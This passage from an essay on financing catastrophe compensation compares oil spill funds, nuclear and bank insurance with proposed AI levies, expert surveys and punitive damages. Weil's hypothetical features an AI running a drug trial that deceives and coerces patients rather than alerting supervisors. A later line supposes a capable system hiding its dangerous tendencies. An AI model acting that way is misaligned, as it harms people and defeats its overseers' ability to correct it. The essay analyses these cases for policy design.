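Oil buyers finance both funds. Any company or public body that receives more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a year contributes by the tonne, according to the IOPC Funds' guide to contributions (2025). Each year the 1992 Fund collects a modest sum for its running costs and for roughly the first £4 million it pays out for each accident. For anything larger, it opens a separate account and bills the oil buyers as claims come in. The bill depends on how much oil each buyer received in the year before the accident, so buying less afterwards doesn't reduce it.

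For March 2026 the 1992 Fund billed £8 million for its general account and £26.5 million for three past spills. A company that received 10 million tonnes of oil in every relevant year would owe about £236,000. The American tax on the same oil, about 73 million barrels, would have been $6.6 million. Some of the gap is because the American fund covers pipelines and drilling rigs as well as tankers. The American fund was also building up a balance, which the international funds do not try to hold.

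Oil buyers have had to pay for other people's accidents many times, whereas the owners of American reactors have never had to honour their pledge under the Price-Anderson Act. The 1992 Fund levied £118 million after the tanker Erika broke up off France in 1999, and £131.5 million after the Hebei Spirit spill off South Korea in 2007. By 2025 the IOPC Funds had dealt with nearly 160 incidents and paid out about $1 billion. These sums are small compared with the cost of a meltdown, but they are the best evidence that an industry will pay after an accident when the law requires it.

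### What Prestige claimants received

In November 2002 the tanker Prestige broke up off north-western Spain. Compensation from the shipowner and the 1992 Fund together was then capped at €171.5 million. By May 2003 the fund's executive committee knew that claims would far exceed this and, according to IOPC Funds papers, decided to pay each claimant only 15 per cent of the assessed loss for the time being.

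Lawyers call paying every claimant the same fraction of their loss pro-rating. If the fund had paid the first claimants in full, it would have run out of money before later claimants had finished calculating their losses. Under pro-rating, a fishing business that had lost €20,000 received about €3,000 from the fund. Spain passed decrees to compensate the victims in full, so the Spanish state initially covered the shortfall, although it had not spilled the oil.

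Spain's Supreme Court settled the damages in December 2018, sixteen years after the spill. It awarded €1,439 million, including environmental and moral damage that the 1992 Fund does not cover, and the fund paid its last €27.2 million into court. Spanish claimants' final share was 15.22 per cent, according to the Comité Maritime International's *The IOPCFunds*, almost exactly the committee's cautious estimate of 2003. The court also held the shipowner's insurer liable up to its policy limit of $1 billion, which the insurer contested in the English courts.

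The oil buyers could have paid more than the £119 million levied on them for the Prestige. That was less than 9 pence for each tonne they had received in 2001, when a tonne of crude oil cost more than £100. Claimants got 15 per cent because the treaty set a low limit, and collecting the money beforehand under the same limit would have left them no better off.

Governments had already agreed on a higher limit that would have raised the Prestige claimants' share to about 23 per cent, but it took effect only in November 2003, a year too late. In May 2003, the month of the 15 per cent decision, they adopted the Supplementary Fund. Its maximum would have raised the share to about 85 per cent.

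### Deepwater Horizon

The American fund faced its hardest test in April 2010, when the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven workers died, and the well released more than 100 million gallons of oil, at least nine times as much as the Exxon Valdez spilled. The 1990 Act required the responsible companies to pay for the whole clean-up but capped their liability for other damage, such as lost fishing income, at $75 million. The cap would not have applied if they had been grossly negligent or had broken federal safety rules, but proving that could have taken years. The fund could have added at most $1 billion.

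BP, which operated the well, did not limit victims' compensation to the cap. In June 2010, under pressure from President Obama, it agreed to put $20 billion into a trust over several years. That August, an independent claims office, the Gulf Coast Claims Facility, took over from BP's own claims staff. Kenneth Feinberg, the lawyer who had run the September 11 victims' compensation fund, led the office. It paid about $6 billion to more than 200,000 people and businesses before a court-supervised settlement replaced it in 2012. People could get an emergency payment without suing, but to get a final payment they had to give up the right to sue BP. Critics complained that this put pressure on families that had run out of money.

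BP and its partners eventually paid about $67 billion in 2018 dollars, including fines and compensation. That is seven times the fund's balance in 2024 and 45 times the amount it can now spend on one spill. At $500 million a year, the per-barrel tax would take 134 years to raise that much. The Congressional Research Service notes that none of the $67 billion counted against the per-spill limit, because the companies paid it directly. The fund gained money from the disaster through a penalty settlement that brings it $76 million a year until 2031.

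So the victims' compensation depended on who had caused the accident. The Congressional Research Service's *Liability and Compensation Issues Raised by the 2010 Gulf Oil Spill* asks lawmakers to consider what would have happened if BP had refused to pay for the response or set up a claims process. The government would then have had to use the fund, and probably a great deal of ordinary public money, while it sued. The result would have been similar if the well had belonged to a small drilling company that wanted to pay but could not.

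BP's shares lost about half their value within two months of the explosion. BP survived by selling tens of billions of dollars' worth of oil fields and other businesses, which buyers still wanted because the accident had not made oil less valuable. A company that sold only AI models might not find buyers after a catastrophe.

### Money in hand and money promised

Collecting a levy before an accident makes money available sooner. American responders can spend on the first day, while the first levies for the Erika fell due nine months after the accident and those for the Prestige after sixteen. The international funds shorten the wait by keeping a little cash in hand. But checking claims often causes more delay than a shortage of cash. After the barge Gulfstream spilled oil off Tobago in February 2024, the 1992 Fund opened a local office within months. By November 2025 it had received 357 claims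 worth $48.5 million and assessed 236 of them, according to the International Spill Control Organization's *Summary of the IOPC Funds Governing bodies meetings*. It had paid 29.8 million Trinidad and Tobago dollars, or about $4.4 million.

A contributor's later bankruptcy also cannot reduce what a fund has already collected. Default is a minor problem for the international funds because their bills are tiny and thousands of ships keep delivering oil after any one spill. Default would be a serious problem for AI because a catastrophe could wipe out the value of the developers that had promised to pay for it. With a levy, a developer that left the business before the accident would also have paid its share.

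A fair levy fills a fund slowly. If the six $50 billion developers from the earlier example each pay their expected harm of $500 million a year, the fund receives $3 billion a year. After ten years it holds $30 billion before interest, which is 6 per cent of a $500 billion catastrophe. Collecting the full $500 billion would take about 167 years, and the industry should expect one such catastrophe in that time. A shared promise from all six developers would raise $90 billion even if their assets lost 70 per cent of their value.

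For a catastrophe of that size, collecting a levy in advance guarantees some money, but far too little, so a government would have to lend the rest and recover it from later levies. The argument for collecting in advance is much stronger for accidents that cost a few billion dollars, because a few years of payments would cover them and victims would otherwise depend on whichever company was at fault for compensation.

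Collecting a levy in advance also ties up money. The American oil industry has paid in billions of dollars that no spill has needed, and refiners pay nothing in 2026 for protection that earlier taxpayers funded. The money is less idle than it looks, because the Treasury has borrowed and spent it. The law requires the government to invest the balance in its own debt, as with other federal trust funds. In a national emergency, the fund would get the money back only if the government could raise the cash elsewhere.

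Collecting later does not avoid the problem altogether, because the international funds bill for the claims they expect, and their estimates can be too high. Oil buyers paid £118 million for the Erika spill and got £51.2 million back, but not until 2012 and 2014. They also recovered nearly half of what they had paid after the Nakhodka spill of 1997. The American law has no comparable refund for careful years.

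A large balance also tempts politicians to draw on it. The White House's *Department of Homeland Security* (2026), part of the 2027 budget request, would take $20 million from the oil spill fund for Coast Guard ships, aircraft and buildings, and $500,000 for research. The 1990 Act allows this, and the Coast Guard does respond to spills. The sum is also less than 6 per cent of the fund's interest for 2024, so if this is a diversion, it is a small one. Automatic budget cuts also affect the fund. In 2026 the government is withholding 5.7 per cent of the emergency money the fund provides, although taxpayers at large never contributed that money.

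Congress has done more damage by letting the taxes lapse. Argus Media's *US Congress allows oil spill tax to expire* estimates that an earlier lapse of the oil spill tax saved refiners and importers more than $1.5 million a day. The Superfund tax also lapsed. Money for that programme began to decline in 1999, and Congress did not bring back the tax on oil until 2022. *Lankford backs bill that would cut oil tax for Superfund cleanup* (Bennett-Steele, 2026) reports that in February 2026 senators were already considering a bill to lower petrol prices by repealing it. One Superfund site in Oklahoma still holds 30 million tons of mining waste.

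An industry pledge is less exposed, since there is no accumulated fund to take and no yearly tax to repeal. The international funds are also outside any single government's budget, and their member states decide together how much to collect. A levy on AI companies would be safest in a body of that kind, with no expiry date on the charge and strict rules about what the money can pay for. Legislators may not want to give up some control in this way.

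### Paying by volume

The per-barrel tax gives an oil company almost no reason to be careful. A refinery pays the same 9 cents a barrel whether its oil arrives in the safest tanker fleet or the worst. The international levy is no better, because it charges the companies that receive oil rather than the shipowners and crews, who can prevent most spills. A tax on volume could reduce spills by reducing the trade in oil, but 9 cents is too small a part of the price of a barrel to do that.

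Other rules have to supply the incentive for caution. In the United States the spiller has to pay the fund back, up to its liability cap and sometimes beyond. The 1990 Act that governs the fund also required tankers to have double hulls, which can keep the oil in when the outer hull tears. Under the treaties, the shipowner's insurer pays first. Economists Kip Viscusi and Richard Zeckhauser would go further and charge each oil operator for the harm it can be expected to cause, so that safer operators would pay a lower levy.

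For AI, the closest thing to a tax per barrel would be a levy on the computing power used in training. Officials could measure that computing power fairly easily, and the levy would make the largest models a little more expensive. But it would work like a flat insurance premium, so the $50 billion firm from the earlier examples would still not pay for the precaution.

A levy can also miss some sources of the risk it is meant to cover. In 2011 the IRS decided that oil from oil sands is not "crude oil" under the tax law, so it isn't taxed, although the fund can still pay to clean up a spill of it. Bills to close the gap were before Congress in 2025. A levy on training runs above a certain size would leave a similar gap, because someone could cause a disaster with a smaller model, or with a model trained abroad and given away free.

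### Claims when nobody knows whose model it was

A levy can compensate victims even when nobody has established which company is responsible, whereas insurance and a pledge to cover a bankrupt rival both depend on a court having found a company liable. Nearly two years after the Gulfstream spill, the barge's true owner was still unclear, partly because somebody had given the shipping registry documents that nobody had verified, but the 1992 Fund was paying claims anyway. The Fund also raised £7 million for a spill that reached Israel's coast in 2021 and that it treated as coming from an unidentified ship.

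In the earlier example of terrorists who design a pathogen with two companies' models, both developers would have paid into the fund before the attack. The fund could compensate the victims' families and then resolve any dispute with the developers, so the families would not have to wait for a court to decide whether either company legally caused the deaths. A patient harmed by a chatbot built on someone else's model would benefit in the same way.

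Victims would still have to prove something about the source of the harm. Under the treaty behind the 1992 Fund, claimants get nothing unless they can show that the pollution came from one or more ships, though they need not say which. This is usually easy for oil, because it is visible and chemists can often tell a ship's cargo from oil that leaked from a pipeline. An AI fund would need a similar rule, requiring victims to show that the harm came from one or more of the models whose developers pay the levy. But a person who falls ill in an epidemic has no way to find out whether the people who made the pathogen had help from a model, let alone from one that the levy covered.

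The fund's staff could investigate more effectively than the families, provided the law gave them access to developers' records of how people had used their models. They could also pay claims on weaker evidence than a court would accept. That would help real victims, but the fund would sometimes pay for harm that AI had no part in, and developers would object that their levy had become a general disaster tax. Before the first claim arrived, legislators would have to decide how much evidence to require, because after a catastrophe there would be too many claimants and too little money to settle the question calmly.

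## Setting the size of the charge

Oil companies pay by the barrel because barrels are easy to count. To make companies careful, a charge would have to vary with the danger each one creates, so whoever sets it must estimate how likely a catastrophe is and how much it would cost. The calculation is then simple, and people who have designed such charges disagree mostly about where to get the probability.

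### Charging for what the firm cannot pay

Take again the firm with $50 billion in assets and a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $500 billion of harm. It already expects to lose $50 million a year, because a catastrophe would take everything it owns. If a regulator charged it the full expected harm of $500 million as well, it would pay twice for the first $50 billion. The charge should cover only the harm beyond the firm's means:

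charge = *p* × (*h* − *a*)

The yearly charge is *p* × (*h* − *a*), where *p* is the yearly probability of the catastrophe, *h* is the harm and *a* is what the firm could pay. For a firm that could pay $50 billion and has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $500 billion in harm, the charge is 1/1,000 × ($500 billion − $50 billion), or $450 million a year. Together with the $50 million a year it already expects to lose, the firm faces the full expected harm of $500 million a year.

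If the regulator halves *p* when the firm takes the $100 million precaution, the charge falls to $225 million and the expected liability to $25 million. Together, these reductions save the firm $250 million a year, so it takes the precaution. A charge that did not fall would give the firm no more incentive to take it than a flat insurance premium would.

A firm with $150 billion would owe $350 million a year, and one with $1 billion would owe $499 million. A firm with $500 billion would owe nothing in advance, because liability alone would give it the right incentive. The $1 billion firm could stay in business only if it earned more than its charge, whereas a minimum-asset rule would shut it out whatever it earned.

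The amount to subtract is what the firm could pay after the catastrophe, which for an AI developer may be much less than its value today. If the firm's assets fell from $50 billion to $15 billion, the charge would be $485 million instead of $450 million. That 8 per cent difference is small compared with the effect of an error in the probability, which can change the charge a hundredfold.

### Two tiers for offshore drilling

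*Deterring and Compensating Oil-Spill Catastrophes* (Viscusi and Zeckhauser 2011), written a year after the Deepwater Horizon explosion, builds a plan for deepwater drilling around the same subtraction. The operator, meaning the company that held the lease and ran the well, would be strictly liable for all direct losses, with no cap. Investigators had found errors by three companies on the Deepwater Horizon, and Viscusi and Zeckhauser thought it impossible to work out each one's share of the blame. Their plan would not require this, because the operator would pay and could recover money from its contractors if its contracts allowed it.

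Under Viscusi and Zeckhauser's proposal, an operator could drill only if it showed that it could pay $20 billion, the size of BP's trust, from its own assets, insurance and partners' commitments. The law then in force required at most $150 million. For losses above $20 billion, the operator would pay a yearly tax into a federal fund. In their example, a well has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing losses above $20 billion, and such losses average $50 billion. The tax is 1/1,000 × ($50 billion − $20 billion), or $30 million a year.

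Viscusi and Zeckhauser considered charging for the whole risk in advance, which would let more firms take part, but they wanted to rely on liability as much as possible. To set a charge in advance, the government has to know every size of spill that might happen and the probability of each, whereas after a spill it has to measure only the harm that occurred. A higher financial requirement therefore reduces guesswork and makes compensation more secure, though fewer firms can meet it. For other industries, they suggest requiring firms to have enough to cover the largest past accident, or an amount that losses have only a 1 in 100 chance of exceeding over ten years.

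The plan relies more on guesswork when the possible harm is larger. In the oil illustration, liability covers $20 billion of an average $50 billion catastrophe. The $50 billion firm could pay only a tenth of its catastrophe, so nine-tenths of its incentive would come from a charge based on an estimate.

The size of the harm is also uncertain because disaster losses have a fat tail, meaning the worst event on record may be several times worse than the second worst. The largest North American oil spill, a 1910 blowout in California, released 9 million barrels, nearly twice as much as the Deepwater Horizon. The September 11 attacks killed nearly 3,000 people, while the deadliest earlier terrorist attack in the United States had killed 168.

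A small difference in the shape of the tail has a large effect on the charge. Suppose that, above $20 billion, each doubling in the size of a loss makes it 3.2 times less likely. The average loss above $20 billion is then about $50 billion, as in the illustration, and the tax is $30 million. If each doubling makes a loss only 2.3 times less likely, the average is about $120 billion and the tax is $100 million. An analyst could not determine from a few past disasters whether 3.2 or 2.3 was right.

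A correct charge will also look too high most of the time. Rare, enormous events account for most of the expected loss, so an industry can pay for decades without causing harm on that scale. Viscusi and Zeckhauser blame the neglect of fat tails for the deficits of public schemes such as the Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation, which insures American company pensions and tends to collect far less than its risks justify.

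### Where the probability can come from

For a $500 billion harm, a plausible range of probabilities gives charges that run from trivial to ruinous.

| Estimated yearly chance | Expected harm a year | Charge on the $50 billion firm | Charge as a share of its assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $5 million | $4.5 million | 0.009 per cent |
| 1 in 10,000 | $50 million | $45 million | 0.09 per cent |
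| 1 in 1,000 | $500 million | $450 million | 0.9 per cent |
| 1 in 100 | $5 billion | $4.5 billion | 9 per cent |

The regulator's estimate does not have to be exact to make a firm careful. If the true chance is 1 in 1,000, the firm will still take the $100 million precaution as long as the estimate is above 1 in 3,000. At 1 in 3,000 the charge is $150 million, and halving it saves $75 million. The firm saves another $25 million in expected liability, so the total saving equals the cost of the precaution. If the estimate is 1 in 10,000, the total saving is less than $50 million and the firm will not take the precaution. If the estimate is ten times too high, a firm worth keeping might close rather than pay $4.5 billion a year.

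Engineers can estimate the probability of an accident without waiting for one to happen. They list the ways a system could fail, estimate the chance of each step and multiply those chances together. Trout's paper on the nuclear precedent notes that nuclear insurers use this kind of causal modelling alongside their own judgement. The result depends on what the engineers include. In the 1970s the insurers' forecast of reactor accidents was fifty times the government's, enough to raise a charge from $9 million to $450 million. The tsunami that hit Fukushima Daiichi in 2011 was 47 feet high. In 2002 the plant's owner had raised its highest projection to between 17.7 and 18.7 feet, and seems to have responded only by lifting one electric pump by eight inches.

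The law professor Gabriel Weil suggests a similar method for AI in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. For each route to catastrophe, evaluators would estimate the chance that a model is capable of it and the chance that a capable model would take it. If the first is 1 in 10 and the second is 1 in 100, that route adds 1 in 1,000 to the total estimated risk. Weil treats this total as a lower bound because the evaluators will miss some routes.

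Near misses are a second source of evidence. Before the Deepwater Horizon disaster, BP had a refinery explosion in Texas that killed fifteen workers and a large spill in Alaska from a corroded pipeline. Viscusi and Zeckhauser think regulators should use such records to choose which companies to watch. A run of small accidents is good evidence that one company is more dangerous than another, but weaker evidence of the absolute chance of a catastrophe, because nobody knows how many small accidents happen for each large one. Raising a company's charge when it reports a near miss also gives its staff a reason not to report.

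Insurers lose money if they misjudge a risk, but the 6 to 10 per cent of the limit that they mentioned to Trout for AI catastrophe cover still can't be read as a probability. Applied to the $450 billion that the firm could not pay, those rates would give a charge of $27 billion to $45 billion a year. The rates include a margin for uncertainty, which insurers need partly because the insurer that wins the business is likely to be the one that underestimated the risk most. They are also for cover against losses of a few hundred million dollars, which are far more likely than losses of $500 billion.

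The remaining option is to ask people who know the technology. Experts can draw on engineering models, near misses and private knowledge, but people judge small probabilities badly. Viscusi and Zeckhauser, drawing on the psychology of Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, report that a 10 per cent chance may count for only 1.2 times as much as a 5 per cent chance in people's decisions, and that people may hardly notice a tenfold fall in a very small risk. The charge on the $50 billion firm depends on such differences. People also overrate recent events, so a survey taken the month after an accident would probably give a higher figure than one taken the month before. The experts who know most about AI models also often work for the companies that would have to pay.

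### A fee for each training run

The government set each nuclear plant's fee for the old Price-Anderson guarantee by multiplying the plant's maximum power output by a fixed number, regardless of safety. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) points out that such a fee could only have influenced how large a plant operators chose to build.

A levy on computing power alone would charge careful and careless developers the same amount for models of the same size. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, Weil, a former carbon tax campaigner, doubts that a similar tax would suit AI. He explains that every ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, so governments can tax each ton, but two models of the same size may differ greatly in danger, depending on how much care their developers took. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial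 Intelligence*, list measurement among the main obstacles to taxing AI activity, along with harm to innovation and the risk that the activity moves elsewhere.

Trout proposes a government scheme called the AI Disaster Insurance Program. Any developer that trained a model above a set size would have to join and pay a fee for each training run. In return, the government would cover losses too large for private insurers. Size would be measured in "effective compute", the number of calculations used in training multiplied by a factor for how efficient the training methods are. If a developer made its methods twice as efficient, the same number of calculations would count as twice as many.

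A government agency would estimate how costly each kind of disaster would be, and a yearly survey would supply the probabilities. The survey would ask independent experts, insurers, government bodies and the developers themselves to estimate, for example, how likely a model of a given size is to cause a particular disaster within a given period. Suppose that, for one size of model, the answers put the chance of a disaster with $500 billion in uninsurable losses at 1 in 10,000, and the chance of one with $2 trillion at 1 in 50,000. The fee for training a model of that size would be $50 million plus $40 million, or $90 million. The fee scale would stay fixed until the next survey, and no developer could start a large training run unless it had taken part in the latest survey.

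Trout argues that this would be cheaper than sending inspectors and would better protect developers' secrets. A developer who knows that a technique is more dangerous than outsiders think could give a higher probability without describing the technique.

Trout also expects developers to learn from the survey questions which dangers they must reduce to lower their fees. I doubt this would work if the fee depends only on effective compute, as he recommends. A developer that spent $100 million on a precaution would then pay the same as a rival of equal size that spent nothing, which is his own complaint about the nuclear fees. A discovery that made every large model safer would lower every developer's fee, but the developer that made it would get only part of the benefit. To reward each developer's own precautions, the survey would have to ask about developers by name, and the respondents would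 need to know what each one was doing. Trout mentions individual fees in passing, but the program would be much stronger if it were based on them.

### Paying experts to be honest

An ordinary survey gives experts little reason to think hard or answer truthfully, and nobody can check their answers, since the catastrophe may never happen. Trout would pay respondents using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule from Prelec (2004), *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*. The rule is designed for questions without a checkable answer. Each respondent picks an answer from a fixed list and predicts what share of the others will pick each answer. Respondents score well if their answer is more common than people predicted.

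Suppose the question is whether the danger from a certain kind of model is "high" or "low". On average, respondents predict that 20 per cent will answer "high", and 40 per cent do. Everyone who answered "high" gets an information score equal to the natural logarithm of the actual share divided by the predicted share, which is ln(0.4/0.2) = ln 2, or about 0.69. Those who answered "low" get ln(0.6/0.8), or about −0.29. (The average prediction here is a geometric mean, which multiplies the predictions together instead of adding them.)

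Respondents also get a score for the accuracy of their predictions. Someone who predicted the 40 and 60 per cent exactly loses nothing, and someone who predicted 20 and 80 loses about 0.10. This second score stops people from lowering the prediction for their own answer to make it look surprising.

Honest answers score better because people treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. For example, experts might agree beforehand that a kind of model is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. If it is dangerous, 40 per cent of them will see worrying evidence, and if it is safe, only 10 per cent will. An expert who has seen such evidence puts the chance that the model is dangerous at 80 per cent and expects 34 per cent of her colleagues to answer "high", while those who have seen none expect 22 per cent. She therefore expects "high" to be more common than the average prediction, even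 though she thinks most people will disagree with her. If the others are honest and there are many of them, she can expect an information score of about 0.17 for answering "high" and −0.12 for answering "low".

There is some evidence that the method works on people. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, asked participants which items they recognized from lists of brand names, scientific terms and the like, a third of which did not exist. The scores heavily penalized people who claimed to recognize the invented items, and participants paid by their scores answered more truthfully. But it is easier to be honest about recognizing a brand than about the chance of a disaster, and the experimenters could check the answers because they had invented the false items.

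The proof behind the rule depends on conditions that AI experts may not meet. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) lists these conditions, which include a large group and a common starting point, meaning that respondents would agree if they had all seen the same evidence. Researchers who have read the same papers on AI risk for years still disagree about it enormously, which suggests that they do not share a starting point. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) notes that the number of respondents needed depends on what they believed beforehand, which the person running the survey does not know.

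Under Prelec's conditions, honest answers give a higher average information score than any other stable pattern of answers. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reports, however, that some dishonest patterns pay at least as well. For example, if everyone who thought "high" said "low" and vice versa, each person's score would be unchanged. This is unlikely to happen by accident. A more ordinary worry is that the rule rewards sincerity, so experts who honestly share a mistake would still be paid, and their mistake would affect the fee.

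The method also needs a fixed list of answers, so the survey would have to offer ranges such as "between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000". A range that wide leaves the fee uncertain by a factor of ten. Narrower ranges would help only if the experts could tell them apart.

### Developers' reasons to lie

A developer that pays the fee gains if the survey understates the danger. Trout suggests either making the payments for honesty very large or leaving a developer's answers out when calculating its own fee.

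The first could be expensive. Suppose 100 people answer the survey, and five of them work for one developer and cut its $450 million charge by 5 per cent, or $22.5 million, by answering "low". In the example above, an expert who had seen worrying evidence gave up about 0.3 of a point by answering "low", so the five would give up 1.5 points in total. Each point would have to be worth about $15 million to remove their incentive to lie. The average honest respondent would then earn about $850,000 a year, which the government could afford. But an honest expert who answered "high" when the model was in fact safe would score −0.83 and owe about $12.6 million, and few professors would accept that risk. The government could promise everyone enough in advance to cover the worst case, but for 100 people this would cost about $1.3 billion, nearly half of the $2.7 billion it would collect from six such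 developers.

Leaving a developer's own answers out of the calculation of its fee is cheaper. Its answers would then affect only its rivals' fees. Trout describes the result as a prisoner's dilemma, in which all the developers would gain by agreeing to understate the danger, but each would do better by breaking the agreement and making its competitors pay more. For the same reason, a developer might exaggerate the danger. The scoring rule would still have to discourage that, although a developer gains less from raising a rival's fee than from lowering its own.

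A secret agreement would get around the remedy, so Trout would impose heavy fines for collusion and reward whistleblowers. He would also make sure that independent experts greatly outnumbered the developers' staff. *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size* (2025) calculates how large a colluding group must be to profit in related survey schemes. In two of its examples, each with 100 respondents, the group needs at least 28 or at least 45 members, depending on the scheme. Six developers with five respondents each would have 30, enough in the first case. The examples also count only what colluders gain from the survey payments, whereas developers would save on their fees too. If everyone answered "low" and predicted that everyone would, each would score zero, but honest respondents in the example above average only about 0.06 of a point. Unless points were worth a great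 deal, a small cut in fees would more than make up for the loss.

Finding independent experts may be harder than finding enough of them. Many of the people best able to judge a frontier model used to work for a developer, receive research money from one, or hope for a job there. Trout would also forbid participants to poll other experts just before the official survey, because the method works only if people predict others' answers from their own knowledge. But other researchers already publish large surveys of AI experts, and participants could base their predictions on those.

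### Punitive damages after a narrow escape

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes that courts set the amount after an AI system has caused a modest harm in a way that suggests it could have caused an uninsurable one. Courts sometimes award punitive damages on top of compensation, usually to punish malice or recklessness. Weil would have them award punitive damages in these cases too, so that the developer pays for the risk of catastrophe as well as for the harm it did.

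His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. When it can't recruit enough patients honestly, it deceives and coerces people into joining instead of telling its supervisors. Some of the patients fall ill and sue. The system was willing to deceive people to reach a goal, and a more capable system with the same tendency might have done something far worse.

Each plaintiff's punitive award would follow a formula:

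*S* = *N* × (*CP* / *CT*) × (*EP* / *EA*)

*N* is the expected harm that no lawsuit could compensate, judged by what the developer knew or should have known when it trained or released the system. *CP* is the plaintiff's ordinary damages, and *CT* is the total ordinary damages the system could be expected to cause. *EP* measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is linked to the catastrophic risk. It equals 1 if precautions that halved the chance of the injury would also halve the chance of catastrophe, and it is smaller if they would barely affect the chance of catastrophe. *EA* is the average of that measure over all the system's injuries.

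Suppose *N* is $450 million, as for the $50 billion firm, and the system causes the expected $20 million of ordinary harm. Half of the harm comes from deceiving patients, where the link is 1, and half from arithmetic mistakes, where it is 0.2, so the average link is 0.6. A deceived patient with $2 million in damages receives punitive damages of $450 million × (2/20) × (1/0.6), or $75 million. A patient with the same damages from an arithmetic mistake receives $15 million. With five patients of each kind, the awards total the full $450 million.

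*N* corresponds to the charge *p* × (*h* − *a*), with the insurance limit in place of the firm's assets. Weil told AXRP that existing policies stop at around $10 billion. He would start with a low limit and raise it for a developer that proved it could buy more cover. The economist Robin Hanson had earlier proposed multiplying damages according to how many warning signs from a checklist a case involved. Weil thinks it is arbitrary to weight every sign equally, and that juries would still have to decide whether, for example, a system was partly self-improving.

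Trout objects that Weil's awards would be an unprecedented use of punitive damages and might be unconstitutional. In the example, the deceived patient's punitive award is more than 37 times the compensation, and Weil accepts that American constitutional law limits the ratio between the two. Trout also doubts that courts could find injuries closely linked to the catastrophic risk, or estimate the link consistently. He expects the awards to be so erratic that a developer might find it safer to invest in good lawyers than in good engineering.

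Viscusi and Zeckhauser would abolish punitive damages for oil spills. They fear that jurors would judge a company by the size of the disaster rather than by whether its precautions were sensible, and they think their tax makes such awards unnecessary. Their worry about hindsight also applies to Weil's proposal, since a jury that has just heard about deceived and injured patients is unlikely to put the risk at 1 in 1,000.

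Weil's best reply is that the estimate gets easier after something has gone wrong. Nobody can yet look at a new model and say how dangerous it is, and if regulators could, he remarks, they might as well decide directly whether to allow it. Once a system has failed, investigators can examine how it failed and what else it might have done. Individual jury awards could be inaccurate, as long as juries were not consistently too harsh or too lenient. A developer deciding how much to spend on safety does not know which jury it will face, so it has to plan for the average award. Errors in a fee set in advance do not average out, because the developer already knows the fee when it decides.

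That answers the complaint about erratic juries better than the one about finding suitable cases. The scheme needs small failures to come well before large ones and to be much more common. If the $50 billion firm's risk shows up in a compensable accident every year, a court can collect $450 million each time. If such accidents happen once in ten years, the award has to be $4.5 billion to have the same effect. If they happen less than about once in 111 years, the award exceeds everything the firm owns, and the firm is judgment-proof again. The accidents therefore have to be at least nine times as common as the catastrophe. Clumsy deception by today's systems may well cause accidents that often, but a more capable system might hide its tendencies until it could do serious damage.

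Developers could also learn to prevent small, embarrassing accidents without reducing the chance of a catastrophe. Weil concedes this in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, and says it is why his formula gives so much weight to the link between the two risks. Halving the number of small accidents would not reduce total punitive damages, because each remaining plaintiff would receive twice as much. But a developer that eliminated small accidents entirely would face no plaintiffs and pay nothing for the remaining risk of catastrophe.

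A yearly fee has no such gap. Besides lawsuits, Weil wants insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard College's (2026) announcement of a talk he gave there in February. A regulator could apply his insight within Trout's program by reopening the fee after a serious failure. If investigators found that a failed system's yearly risk had been 1 in 100 rather than 1 in 1,000, the developer would owe $4.5 billion for that year instead of $450 million. It would already have paid part of that, and no plaintiff would have to sue.

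## Dividing the charge among contributors

If a regulator could estimate each company's danger separately, it could charge each one accordingly. This isn't always possible, because the law may fix one sum for the whole industry, or the danger may come from what several companies do together. In those cases the regulator needs an allocation rule, a formula that divides the total among the contributors. The schemes for reactors, oil, banks and nuclear exports all use different rules, and the choice of rule affects which companies take care and which stay in the industry.

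### Counting reactors and weighing oil

Price-Anderson's equal shares avoid the need to estimate probabilities, but they require a decision about what counts as one reactor. The Congressional Research Service calculates that, under the exception for plants made up of small reactors, the owner of a plant with six 120-megawatt reactors would owe at most $165.9 million after a severe accident, whereas the owner of six large reactors would owe $995.6 million. The exception is reasonable, since the whole plant of small reactors would generate less power than many single reactors do.

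The regulator sets the amount of compulsory insurance for reactors too small to belong to the pool, using a formula that includes the reactor's capacity and the local population density. The amount must fall between $4.5 million and $74 million. The formula partly reflects how much harm an accident could do, but not how well the operator runs the plant.

The international oil funds charge by the tonne, which is harder to manipulate than a charge per company because a buyer that splits in two still receives the same amount of oil. But buyers below a threshold of 150,000 tonnes owe nothing, so a buyer of 280,000 tonnes could avoid the charge by becoming two buyers of 140,000. The treaty therefore adds together what companies under common control receive in the same country. A levy on AI developers above a minimum size would need the same provision.

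### What banks pay for deposit insurance

American banks pay a charge that varies with risk to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which repays depositors when a bank fails. Until 1993 every bank paid the same rate on its deposits, however much risk it took. After a wave of failures in the 1980s, Congress ordered the FDIC to charge by risk.

The FDIC charges each bank a rate multiplied by its size, measured since 2011 as its assets minus its equity, or roughly everything it has borrowed. The rate depends mainly on how likely the bank is to fail. Government examiners grade each bank from 1 (sound) to 5 on its capital, the quality of its loans, its management and a few other points. For banks with at least $10 billion in assets, the FDIC combines this grade with estimates of how well the bank could survive losses on its loans or a sudden loss of funding. It then adjusts the result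 by up to a fifth, depending on how much the bank's failure would cost the insurance fund.

Under the schedule that took effect in 2023, these larger banks pay between 2.5 and 42 cents a year per $100 of assets minus equity. A bank with $100 billion on that measure pays $25 million a year at the lowest rate and $420 million at the highest, which gives it good reason to improve its grade.

The FDIC can set such rates because banks fail fairly often. More than 500 American banks failed between 2008 and 2015, so its analysts could check which features of a bank's accounts had predicted failure. Nobody has comparable records for AI catastrophes. Charging by risk has also been politically difficult. From 1996 to 2006, the law barred the FDIC from charging most healthy banks because its fund had reached its target, so more than nine in ten banks paid nothing. These banks could take on more risk,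 up to a point, without paying for it.

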